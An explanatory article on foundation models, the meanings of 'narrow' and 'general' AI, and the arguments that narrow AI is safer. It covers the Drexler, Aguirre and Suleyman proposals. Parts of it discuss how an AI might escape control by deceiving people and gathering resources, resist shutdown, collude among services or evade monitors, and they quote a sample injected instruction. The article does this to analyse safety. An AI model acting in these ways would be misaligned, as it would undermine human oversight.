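# Foundation models and the distinction between narrow and general AI

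## What do "narrow" and "general" mean for an AI system?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developers train on a broad body of data and that they or others can then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. For decades before such models existed, engineers built a separate system for each task. Researchers came to call those systems narrow AI, in contrast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with roughly the breadth of the human mind. Foundation models are hard to classify this way. For example, a bank can take a model that writes poems and debugs software and offer it to customers only as a guide to opening an account. Whether the result counts as narrow depends on whether the word refers to how the system learned, what it can do, or what its operator lets people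 use it for.

### One system for each task

The older way to build an AI system starts with a specific task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build such systems, which it calls task-specific AI. Developers collect example inputs, each paired with the correct answer, and train a system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also handle new inputs correctly. This procedure, called supervised learning, is used for tasks such as credit scoring and screening job applicants. Developers usually have to build a new system from scratch for each new task.

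An image classifier, for example, assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled. It was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights. Whenever such a network gives a wrong answer in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers may eventually detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. AlexNet was much more accurate on ImageNet than earlier systems, but it could only choose labels from its list.

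Game programs had the same limit. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, observed that it could not readily apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They made a similar complaint about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move it into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compared this to a person needing brain surgery before each new kind of task.

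AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), came closer to generality. DeepMind gave it only the rules of a game and had it play against itself, starting from random moves. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The same learning method worked for all three games, but it produced a separate, specialized network for each. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

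### Where the terms came from

Researchers dissatisfied with this state of affairs spread the terms "narrow" and "general". Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI "in its own sense", as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

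Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that they did not have to be conscious.

The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using it as the opposite of "strong AI". Goertzel disliked that pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly dismissive of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" in a different sense, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

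*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of Pennachin and Goertzel's book, described narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. By their definition, an AGI had to both solve complex problems in many domains and control itself autonomously, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

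The current term "general-purpose AI" refers only to breadth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any model or system that can do many kinds of task and is not confined to a single function or field. The system does not have to direct itself or equal a human being. Breadth is a matter of degree, and Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general.

### Foundation models and their parts

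The term "foundation model" comes from a large group of researchers at Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data themselves. In the paper's example, the model predicts the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody has to label the data, so the cost of labelling no longer limits how much a developer can use.

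The group considered other names but found "language model" too restrictive, because the approach also works for images, proteins and much else. "General-purpose model" conveyed the range of uses but not that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. The group chose "foundation" because it suggested something incomplete that others build on, and whose soundness matters to everything built on it, since adapted models inherit its flaws. The group said nobody could yet tell whether these models were a sound foundation.

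Bommasani and colleagues also placed foundation models in a thirty-year trend towards AI applications sharing more of their parts. Machine learning, which took hold in the 1990s, let many applications use the same learning algorithm, though for language and images experts still had to write much of the task's logic by hand. Deep learning, from about 2010, let applications use the same network design, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. By this account, AlphaZero belongs to the deep learning stage, because it used the same design for each game but was trained afresh each time. Reusing trained models was not wholly new, since vision researchers had long trained networks on ImageNet and then adapted them to other image tasks.

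Building a bank's customer-service chatbot can illustrate the rest of the basic vocabulary. A language model reads and predicts text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. *Pretraining* is the first, broad round of training, in which the model typically learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is the *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or do a particular job.

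*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A developer uses it to turn the base model into an assistant, and the bank could fine-tune the assistant again on its own records of customer enquiries. Wang and colleagues point out that the bank could do this without knowing how the original model was built, and that the model's builders need not know what the bank plans to use it for.

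The bank can also restrict the chatbot to its products without any training, by writing a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's messages. Either way, the chatbot is a *derivative*, which is any application or model that someone makes by prompting, fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a foundation model. A *latent capability* is something a model can do with the right prompting, tools or further training but does not show in ordinary use. For example, the bank's chatbot may well be able to write software, though no customer has ever asked it to.

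### Three senses of "narrow"

People who agree on all the facts about a system can still label it differently. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, as their example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them.

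Adapted language models are similarly hard to classify. Bommasani and colleagues describe building "task-specific models" on a foundation. But Wang and colleagues consider a general-purpose model still general-purpose after it is fine-tuned for a single prediction task, because it still relies on the broad internal representation it acquired in pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also still counts a model as general-purpose after adaptation.

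Much of the confusion arises because "narrow" can describe three different properties. A system is narrow in objective if its developers trained it to optimise one simple measure. It is narrow in competence if it can do only a small range of tasks, however anyone uses it. It is narrow in deployment if its operator offers or permits it for only a small range of tasks, even if it could do others.

| System | Narrow in objective | Narrow in competence | Narrow in deployment |
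|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base language model | Yes | No | No |
| Bank's chatbot built on a general model | No | No | Yes |

The Go program was trained only to win at Go, it can only play Go, and people use it only for Go. While most AI systems were like this, there was little reason to distinguish between the three properties.

A base language model has a narrow training objective but a wide range of abilities. It is trained to predict the next token, which is about as simple an objective as winning at Go, yet it can translate, summarise and write code, and its developer has not limited it to any one of these tasks.

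The chatbot's entry under "objective" is debatable. After pretraining, the underlying model's developer trained it further for other ends, such as following instructions and giving answers that human raters prefer, so no single simple measure describes all of its training. Someone who gives most weight to pretraining might write "partly". The entry under "competence" is firmer, because a system prompt changes none of the model's weights. The bank has limited what it offers customers, but it may still be drawing on much of the model's breadth. Kerry and Mishra report that customer-service chatbots increasingly use generative models to classify requests, retrieve information and personalise replies as well as to converse, work that once took several separate models.

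These distinctions make the earlier disagreements look smaller. The disagreement over AlphaFold is about how broad a competence can be and still count as narrow. The disagreement over adapted language models is partly about whether the label should depend on a model's competence or its deployment. This matters in practice because, according to *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), developers who want a model for one domain now typically fine-tune a general model instead of training a new one.

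### Narrowness as a question of who adapts the system

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sets all three senses aside and argues that defining narrowness by the number of tasks no longer works. In his view, calling a modern language model narrow because it "only does language" makes the word meaningless, while calling it general because it does many things with language erases the distinction. He instead defines a system as narrow with respect to a deployment context if, whenever a change in that context requires the system to behave differently, a person outside the system makes the necessary adjustment rather than the system itself.

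If the bank launches a new savings account, somebody has to rewrite the chatbot's system prompt, add a document for it to consult, or fine-tune the model again. The chatbot is therefore narrow by Kriuk's definition, and so are most foundation models, however capable. "The human is the adaptation mechanism", he writes, and calling the work "prompting" instead of "training" does not change that. He describes such models as flexible, because people can configure them for thousands of tasks, but not adaptive, because they do not configure themselves.

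Narrowness in this sense comes in degrees, and Kriuk proposes a rough index of its opposite:

α = (1 − *h* / *h*ₘₐₓ) × ρ

Here *h* is the average number of settings that people must choose to apply the system to a task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs fifty settings, and an adaptive system needs five and performs 95% as well, the adaptive system's index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs all fifty settings scores zero, however well it performs. The monograph presents the index as a conceptual framework and reports no experiments, so it has not yet been shown that the index can rank real systems sensibly.

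The definition does account for the continuing human work that talk of "general-purpose" models leaves out, such as writing prompts, choosing what a model should retrieve, and retraining it when conditions change. It also revives an old concern. In 2012, Adams and colleagues' first requirement for AGI was that new tasks should not require anyone to reprogram the system, and they specified that any changes to its structure should come from the system itself. This is close to the autonomy that Pennachin and Goertzel had combined with breadth.

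Kriuk's basic definition is less successful at distinguishing small interventions from large ones. Adams and colleagues, discussing Watson, separated educating a system from reprogramming it. Deep Blue needed reprogramming before it could do anything but play chess, whereas the bank's chatbot needs a paragraph about the new account, as a human clerk would. Under the basic definition, both machines are narrow for the same reason. A later version of Kriuk's index gives more weight to more significant settings, but it would have to rely entirely on those weights to distinguish the two machines.

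There is also some doubt about which design choices should count against a system's adaptiveness. Kriuk allows an adaptive system to have settings that its designers fix once for all tasks, yet he counts the composition of the pretraining data, which is such a setting, against foundation models. If we leave out such choices, a model that handles an unfamiliar request after one sentence of instruction looks considerably more adaptive than he judges it to be.

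The largest omission from Kriuk's definition is competence, which he leaves out deliberately because he treats capability and narrowness as independent. A network that can only play chess and a language model that can write malicious code may both be narrow on his definition, so it is a poor guide to the harm either could do. A system can also become less narrow in his sense without gaining any new skill. If the bank let its chatbot revise its own system prompt whenever the bank's products changed, the chatbot would be less narrow by his measure, even though the underlying model's abilities would be unchanged and customers could still use the chatbot only for banking.

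## Why has narrow AI been thought safer?

People who prefer narrow AI to general AI usually say they want to avoid harm, but they have different harms and different kinds of narrowness in mind. They make four arguments, and a system can be safe according to one and unsafe according to another.

The capability argument is that a narrow system cannot do anything very dangerous. The breadth argument is that it lacks the range of skills to act on its own in the world, even if it could do damage within its field. The testing argument is that people can specify, test and verify a system more easily when its task has clear bounds. The services argument is that if many bounded services do the work across the economy, no single agent could take control. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own actions.

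Three people have built detailed proposals on these arguments. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services. He was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Anthony Aguirre called on humanity in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to stop short of AGI and build "Tool AI" instead. He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would aim for AI that far exceeds human performance in specific fields.

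| Argument | What has to be narrow | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Competence | Suleyman; Aguirre for some systems |
| Breadth | Competence, unless the system has little autonomy | Aguirre |
| Testing | Objective and deployment | Drexler; Aguirre |
| Services | The task and authority of each service | Drexler |

### A narrow system lacks dangerous capabilities

The capability argument has three premises: a system must have certain abilities to cause a particular harm, a narrow system has only the abilities its task requires, and that task requires none of the abilities needed for that harm. All three hold for a Go program. Nobody can prompt it into writing malicious software, so its safety does not depend on anyone's good intentions. The argument applies to systems that are narrow in competence. The second premise is false of the bank's chatbot, which is narrow only in deployment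 and has abilities its task does not require.

Suleyman favors narrower systems because he worries about general superintelligence. Its developers would have to contain it, which means keeping it secure and under control, and align it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. Because the system would keep improving, they could never stop doing either, and every other company and government would have to do the same. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee success. He would rather build a series of "domain specific superintelligences" with limited autonomy, which he says would pose less severe alignment and containment problems.

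He does not explain in detail why they would. The capability argument could explain it, but some of his examples fit that argument better than others. Medicine is at least a recognisable field, although Microsoft's own diagnostic system works by coordinating general language models. His AI companion fits less well. It would help its owner learn, act and be productive, and adapt to the rest of that person's life, so it is hard to name an ability it could do without.

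Specialised models in chemistry and biology raise a more serious difficulty, because they cast doubt on the third premise. Fabio Urbina and colleagues described the best-known case in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested what would happen if someone used their model for finding new medicines to look for poisons. In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new compounds that the model predicted would be more toxic than the known ones.

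The researchers made none of these compounds, and the toxicity figures were only predictions. Someone would also still have to manufacture and deliver a weapon. The study is now too old to be a good guide to what chemistry models can do, but it remains a clear counterexample to the idea that narrow AI is harmless. The model could not hold a conversation or plan anything, and it was narrow in all three of the senses that apply to a Go program. Its competence in its own field made it dangerous, because avoiding poisons requires knowing what makes a molecule poisonous.

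The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, dealt with a similar problem by leaving something out. They trained the model on roughly nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. The finished model did poorly on the sequences of such viruses, as they had intended. (The makers of the protein model ESM3 had also filtered the data for its open version.)

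A defender of the capability argument can cite Evo 2 and reply that if a narrow system still has a dangerous ability, its developers can make it narrower in exactly that respect. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Evo 2 is quite broad within biology, and its risk is lower because it lacks one family of data, which the developers had to identify in advance. By the same reasoning, a very broad model that lacked the right piece of knowledge would also be safer. Breadth then matters less directly, by determining how many dangers the developers have to anticipate. There are none for a Go program and few for a drug-discovery model, but nobody could be confident of having identified them all for a general model. Evo 2's weights are also public, so its developers cannot control how other people modify it.

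Aguirre accepts that narrow tools can be dangerous. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says that a tool is not automatically safe but is not inherently unsafe either, and compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He gives the example of a malicious person with enough money to hire chemists to design a weapon, who at present would have to find them and persuade them to take part in a crime. A capable and obedient AI system could remove that obstacle. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough while responsible organisations control access to such systems. Once a developer releases a powerful system for anyone to modify, users can probably remove the safeguards, so he would restrict what developers may publish, much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology.

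### A narrow system lacks the breadth to act on its own

The breadth argument is about loss of control rather than misuse. To escape human control, a system would probably have to understand its own situation, make long-term plans, persuade or deceive people, and obtain money or computing power. A system without most of these skills could not escape, however capable it was in its own field. If its developers gave it a badly chosen goal, it would fail at its job but could not pursue that goal elsewhere. The drug-discovery model could not escape human control, although a poisoner could use it.

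Aguirre makes the argument more precise by defining AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one of these properties worry him least. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program (intelligent). In his view, systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. He wants nobody to build systems with all three, at least until someone can guarantee they are safe.

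On this view, narrowness is only one of several ways to avoid danger. Aguirre would allow general systems that perform at a human level but not above it. He would also allow "oracles", which answer questions but take no action, even if they are smart and general. He is therefore defending tools, whether narrow or general. A general model behind a bank's chatbot could count as one if it had little autonomy.

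People were arguing about tools of this kind long before language models existed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed them in 2012 in a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. An advanced AI could likewise calculate which action would best serve some purpose and show people the result and its reasoning, whereas an agent would also perform the action.

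Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied the same year that Google Maps has an unusually easy job. Its users mostly want a short journey, so the program has a simple measure of a good route. A machine planning a cure for a disease or a reform of the economy would have to search an enormous number of plans, each with countless consequences, and decide which were worth showing to anyone. To do that well, it would already need a good representation of what people care about, which was the problem Karnofsky's proposal was supposed to avoid. Letting a person make the final decision also offers little protection if that person cannot understand the plan.

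The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that even if tools are safe, competition would push people to turn them into agents. First, a system that needs a person to approve every action can work no faster than that person, so a competitor who removes the approval step gains speed and saves a salary. Second, agents should become more intelligent than tools. Choosing which data to collect, how long to spend on a problem, when to consult a database and how to alter one's own design are all actions, and a system that learns to take them well will also learn other things better. Firms that kept to tools would fall behind, so a world of tools would be unstable.

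If Gwern is right, the breadth argument offers little reassurance even if it is true of every narrow system in use, because those systems will not stay narrow. Drexler's 2019 report contains a partial answer, which is to separate the development of a system from its use. Developers can collect experience from many copies of a product, such as millions of miles driven by self-driving cars, and use it to train the next version, while each copy does its job without learning. Drexler saw little reason why an online translation system should also have to do the work of an AI developer. On this account, many of the advantages Gwern attributes to agents would belong to the development process, and the product could remain a tool. Gwern's economic argument is harder to answer this way, because a product that never learns can still be faster without a human supervisor.

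Drexler later became less sure of the incentives. In 2019 he called the incentives to build risky, self-transforming agents "remarkably small", because services could provide the same value. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were worth more than equally capable systems made of task-focused parts. But he wrote that language models had made general agents look easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them.

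Aguirre does not expect the market to solve the problem. He wants governments to prevent AGI, partly through caps on computing power, and argues that this would sacrifice less than it seems to. Some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already fairly narrow, and he thinks physicists and doctors can make great progress with tools like these. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and counts this as a real loss. But if AGI offers benefits that tools cannot provide, people can still have them once someone finds a safe way to build it, whereas a disastrous mistake might be permanent. His more recent essay, "Control Inversion", announced on the Keep the Future Human website, addresses the motive for racing. According to its subtitle, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". A government that believed this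 would have less reason to want to build them first.

Suleyman concedes much of Gwern's point about competition. He says that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that overcoming this collective action problem would require companies and governments to coordinate. Neither he nor Aguirre shows that such coordination is likely, so Gwern's argument remains strong as long as developers are free to compete.

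Suleyman's own company illustrates the pressure. The website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises specialised models for transcription, speech and images, which fit his 2025 plan well, but also a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and a coding model that the company calls "agentic". *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft code, published in September 2026, as a 37-page document on keeping humans in control, meant to guide models from 2027. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

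*No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by December 2026 he was predicting that AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks by 2028 at the latest. He expected the systems to be excellent planners and decision makers, and said this was why safety, alignment and containment were the priority. He also said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the most advanced models because being at the frontier costs so much. He was describing AI that humans control but that is no longer obviously confined to a domain.

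### A bounded task is easier to specify, test and verify

If a system has one well-defined task, people can describe the inputs it will receive and say what a good output looks like. They can then test it on a large sample of those inputs before releasing it. If the system does not change after release, its performance in the tests should be a good guide to its performance in use. This testing argument requires the task, the training objective and the use to be narrow, but it does not require the system to have limited knowledge or capabilities.

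Drexler deliberately chose an example in which the system would know a great deal. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text, and then stops. Deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could help it translate better, and he was willing to let it have superhuman knowledge of them all. He thought it would still be safe because it would use this knowledge only to translate.

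His reason was that optimisation constrains a system as well as improving it. Suppose developers reward a translation system both for accuracy and for using little computing power. Any computation it spends on something other than translation lowers its score, so training should tend to eliminate that computation. The harder developers optimise the system for translation, the less unrelated computation it should do.

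Drexler used similar reasoning to answer a standard worry about advanced AI, known as instrumental convergence. Almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help it achieve that goal. But a translation system's goal ends when it finishes each document, so it has no future project that would benefit from extra computers or continued existence. Drexler added that even an extremely intelligent system could have such a limited goal, because intelligence and goals can vary independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this the orthogonality thesis, and writers on AI risk more often cite it to show that a very intelligent machine might have terrible goals.

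Aguirre asks for stricter assurance, at least for systems with some autonomy. He wants developers to state the probability that a system will exceed its limits and give a reason to believe that figure, as engineers in other safety-critical industries do when they calculate the average time between failures. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. When he wrote, researchers could prove simple properties of fairly short programs, and he hoped that AI would help them prove much more. A proof might cover only the wrapper, the ordinary software around a model. It would then limit the model's effects on the outside world without revealing how the model works internally.

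However, ordinary testing can miss weaknesses in even the narrowest systems. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. KataGo had these weaknesses despite having a precisely defined task, an unambiguous measure of success and millions of games of training. Aguirre mentions such weaknesses as a drawback of narrowness. They are harmless in Go, but a medical or military system might have them too.

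General models put to narrow uses pose another problem for the argument. Drexler's point about optimisation applies to a system that developers train only to translate. If a company instead takes a general language model and instructs it to translate, the model's training has rewarded a huge variety of abilities and never penalised it for being able to do other things. The input is also less bounded than it appears, because a text can contain anything, including instructions. If a document contains the sentence "ignore the rest and write me a poem", the system's task is to translate that sentence, but whether it does so depends on the model.

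In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler acknowledged this was a real change. Language models have learned to imitate many kinds of people, and he thought they could easily be led to act like a dangerous agent, whether or not doing so was rational for them. Depending on the prompt, the same model might pursue a limited goal or propose a plan to conquer the world. He still thought the example of translation had held up. Developers could use fine-tuning, human feedback and prompts to keep a general model focused on a task, and he described the result as "flawed, but bounded".

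That reply preserves part of the testing argument. A bank can test its chatbot on questions about accounts and loans far more thoroughly than anyone could test a general assistant on everything, and it can be reasonably confident in the chatbot's answers to similar questions. But it cannot conclude from those tests how the chatbot will respond to an unusual request outside banking. This hardly matters if the chatbot is competent only at banking, because it can do little with such a request. If it is derived from a general model, however, most of what it can do is untested.

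### An economy of services contains no single agent able to take control

The services argument starts from Drexler's view that AI could become superintelligent through the gradual automation of AI research. This research consists of many tasks done by people, such as searching for better network designs and testing the results, and developers can automate these one at a time. As they do so, research speeds up, including research on automation. AI then improves rapidly through the work of many people and programs, without any program having to redesign itself. Drexler thought it unlikely that, as in the traditional scenario, one machine would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use its new intelligence to do so again, and soon surpass everyone.

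This network would offer services, including creating new ones. If a customer asked for something that no existing system could do, some programs would interpret the request and ask for clarification, others would propose and build a solution, and others would test it and monitor it in use. In time the services could cover practically everything people want done, which is why Drexler called the idea "comprehensive AI services". The collection would be as capable as an AGI, but every part would have a bounded task.

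The argument for safety adds two premises to this picture. The first is that the collection of services would not behave like a single agent. Belonging to the same economy does not make competing companies pursue one shared goal, and Drexler argued that the same is true of competing AI services. The second is that people who already had such services would gain little by building a unified agent. If somebody built one anyway, AI security services that were already highly capable could help restrain it.

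Under this argument, each service can have broad knowledge and great intelligence, but its assignment and authority are limited. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to how human organisations carry out large projects. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, people would choose between them with the help of AI critics, and specialised systems would carry out the pieces within fixed budgets. Other systems would check the results so that people could revise the plan, and no system would need a goal beyond its own assignment.

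The parts might conspire, but the essay argues that they would need a shared aim and a way to cooperate, and that designers can make both hard to develop. Designers can train the systems differently, restrict their communication, and give them opposing roles, such as proposing a plan and finding fault with it. People could then trust the outcome without trusting every component, as they do with a well-run institution.

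Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of increasingly good services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. That fairly describes how most people came to use AI, but the services did not develop as readers of Drexler's report had expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models. The report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, which turned out to be costly. In a comment on the retrospective, one reader objected that AI was moving away from millions of separate systems and towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

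Both criticisms affect the safety argument as well as the forecast. If thousands of services derive from the same base model, they are less independent than competing companies. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that adapted models inherit the flaws of their foundation, and in an economy of services this would apply to all of them, including those that check other systems' work. A checker may overlook an error because it has the same blind spot as the system that made it. If the base model has a hidden tendency to behave badly, both systems may have it.

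Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early general language model. In 2023 he admitted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single technology now provided translation, conversation, medical answers and computer code. He had also argued that a unified general system would be more complex to build than a set of services, an argument he now considered significantly weakened but not refuted. But he maintained that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one general model to many focused roles. They can also use training and prompting to make the adapted models differ from one another, and need not give them persistent memory or let them communicate. It is unclear how much these steps differentiate models that share most of their training, and whether the models can check each other depends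 largely on that difference.

Drexler has since argued, in the 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, that specialisation will return. He reasons that the cost of training a model grows with the square of its size, because a larger model needs more computation per token and more tokens. For the price of one model with 500 billion weights, a developer could train a hundred models with 50 billion each. Large general models would then mainly direct smaller specialist models, which would itself be a specialised job. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools and draws on 59 databases.

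A director of this kind is also a weak point in the safety argument. Drexler notes that a model specialising in coordination could command enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. No other component would be better placed to take control. He suggests limiting what the coordinator knows and monitoring its instructions to the specialists. Monitoring is feasible while the instructions are in ordinary language, but he also expects models to begin exchanging numerical representations instead of words. That would be more efficient but much harder for people to read, and his claim that systems of specialists are easier to oversee depends on people being able to read these exchanges.

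Drexler and Aguirre both favour large systems made of parts that people can control, but they now disagree sharply on policy. Aguirre would rely heavily on caps on computing power. Drexler thinks such caps will become less effective as training gets cheaper, because dangerous capabilities could then be spread over many small models instead of a few large ones that governments can easily monitor. He considers restricting development a less and less promising route to safety and would put more effort into using AI for defence.

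Drexler never claimed that an economy of services would be safe in every respect. His 2019 report has a chapter on the risks, which include helping people build dangerous agents, empowering malicious users and making addictive products. In 2023 he wrote that he expected the main threat to come from careless, malicious or power-hungry people. The services argument doesn't address this threat, because a service that does only what its customer asks will also do what a bad customer asks.

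## How did predicting the next word produce broadly capable models?

Drexler had reason to expect a separate system for each service, since developers in early 2019 still usually worked that way. Language models then learned to translate, answer questions and do thousands of other jobs by training on the single task of predicting the next token. Researchers had used that task for decades without producing anything so versatile, so it can only be part of the explanation. The rest lies mostly in the text the models had to predict, together with the size of the networks and the computing power used to train them.

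### The training objective

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over all positions in the text:

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token given the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

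If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats, so the model has little left to gain on tokens it already predicts well. If the right tokens in a three-token text get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

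Nobody specifies how the network should arrive at its guesses. Whatever lowers the loss stays, and three short fragments show how much that can involve:

- "The capital of Australia is ___". The best guess requires a fact. A model that knew only which words often occur near "Australia" might prefer Sydney.
- "She bought three notebooks at £4 each and a pen for £2, so she paid £___". Here the model needs a sum.
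- "Tom left his letter in the desk. While he was out, Anna moved it to the attic. Tom came home and went straight to the ___". The letter is in the attic, but Tom believes it is in the desk, so the model has to keep track of what a character knows.

A model could correctly complete any one fragment of text, such as a sum, by luck or memory. But the training text contains an enormous number of such fragments, most of them unique, so learning a method that works for all sums lowers the loss more than memorizing a few. Early in training, a network can improve a great deal by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Once it has learned those, more of the remaining loss comes from words that require knowledge or inference to predict.

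*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the same point in terms of compression. A good predictor is equivalent to a good compressor, because text to which a model assigns a high probability takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots" because they hold that the models only recombine familiar word patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this view by describing invented languages to several models. The rules ran against the patterns of ordinary text, and the prompts contained no examples of correct output. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched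 the answer key exactly. The models' output still tended towards familiar-looking text, and a base model shifted less than the others. So next-token training can produce something more abstract than word association, though the experiment does not identify what.

### GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model, from 2018, on books and then had to fine-tune it on labelled examples for each task. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning. They collected about eight million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and rated well, and trained networks of up to 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token of these pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

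They then tested the largest network on standard tasks by writing each one as a text for it to continue. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people online often write that abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version.

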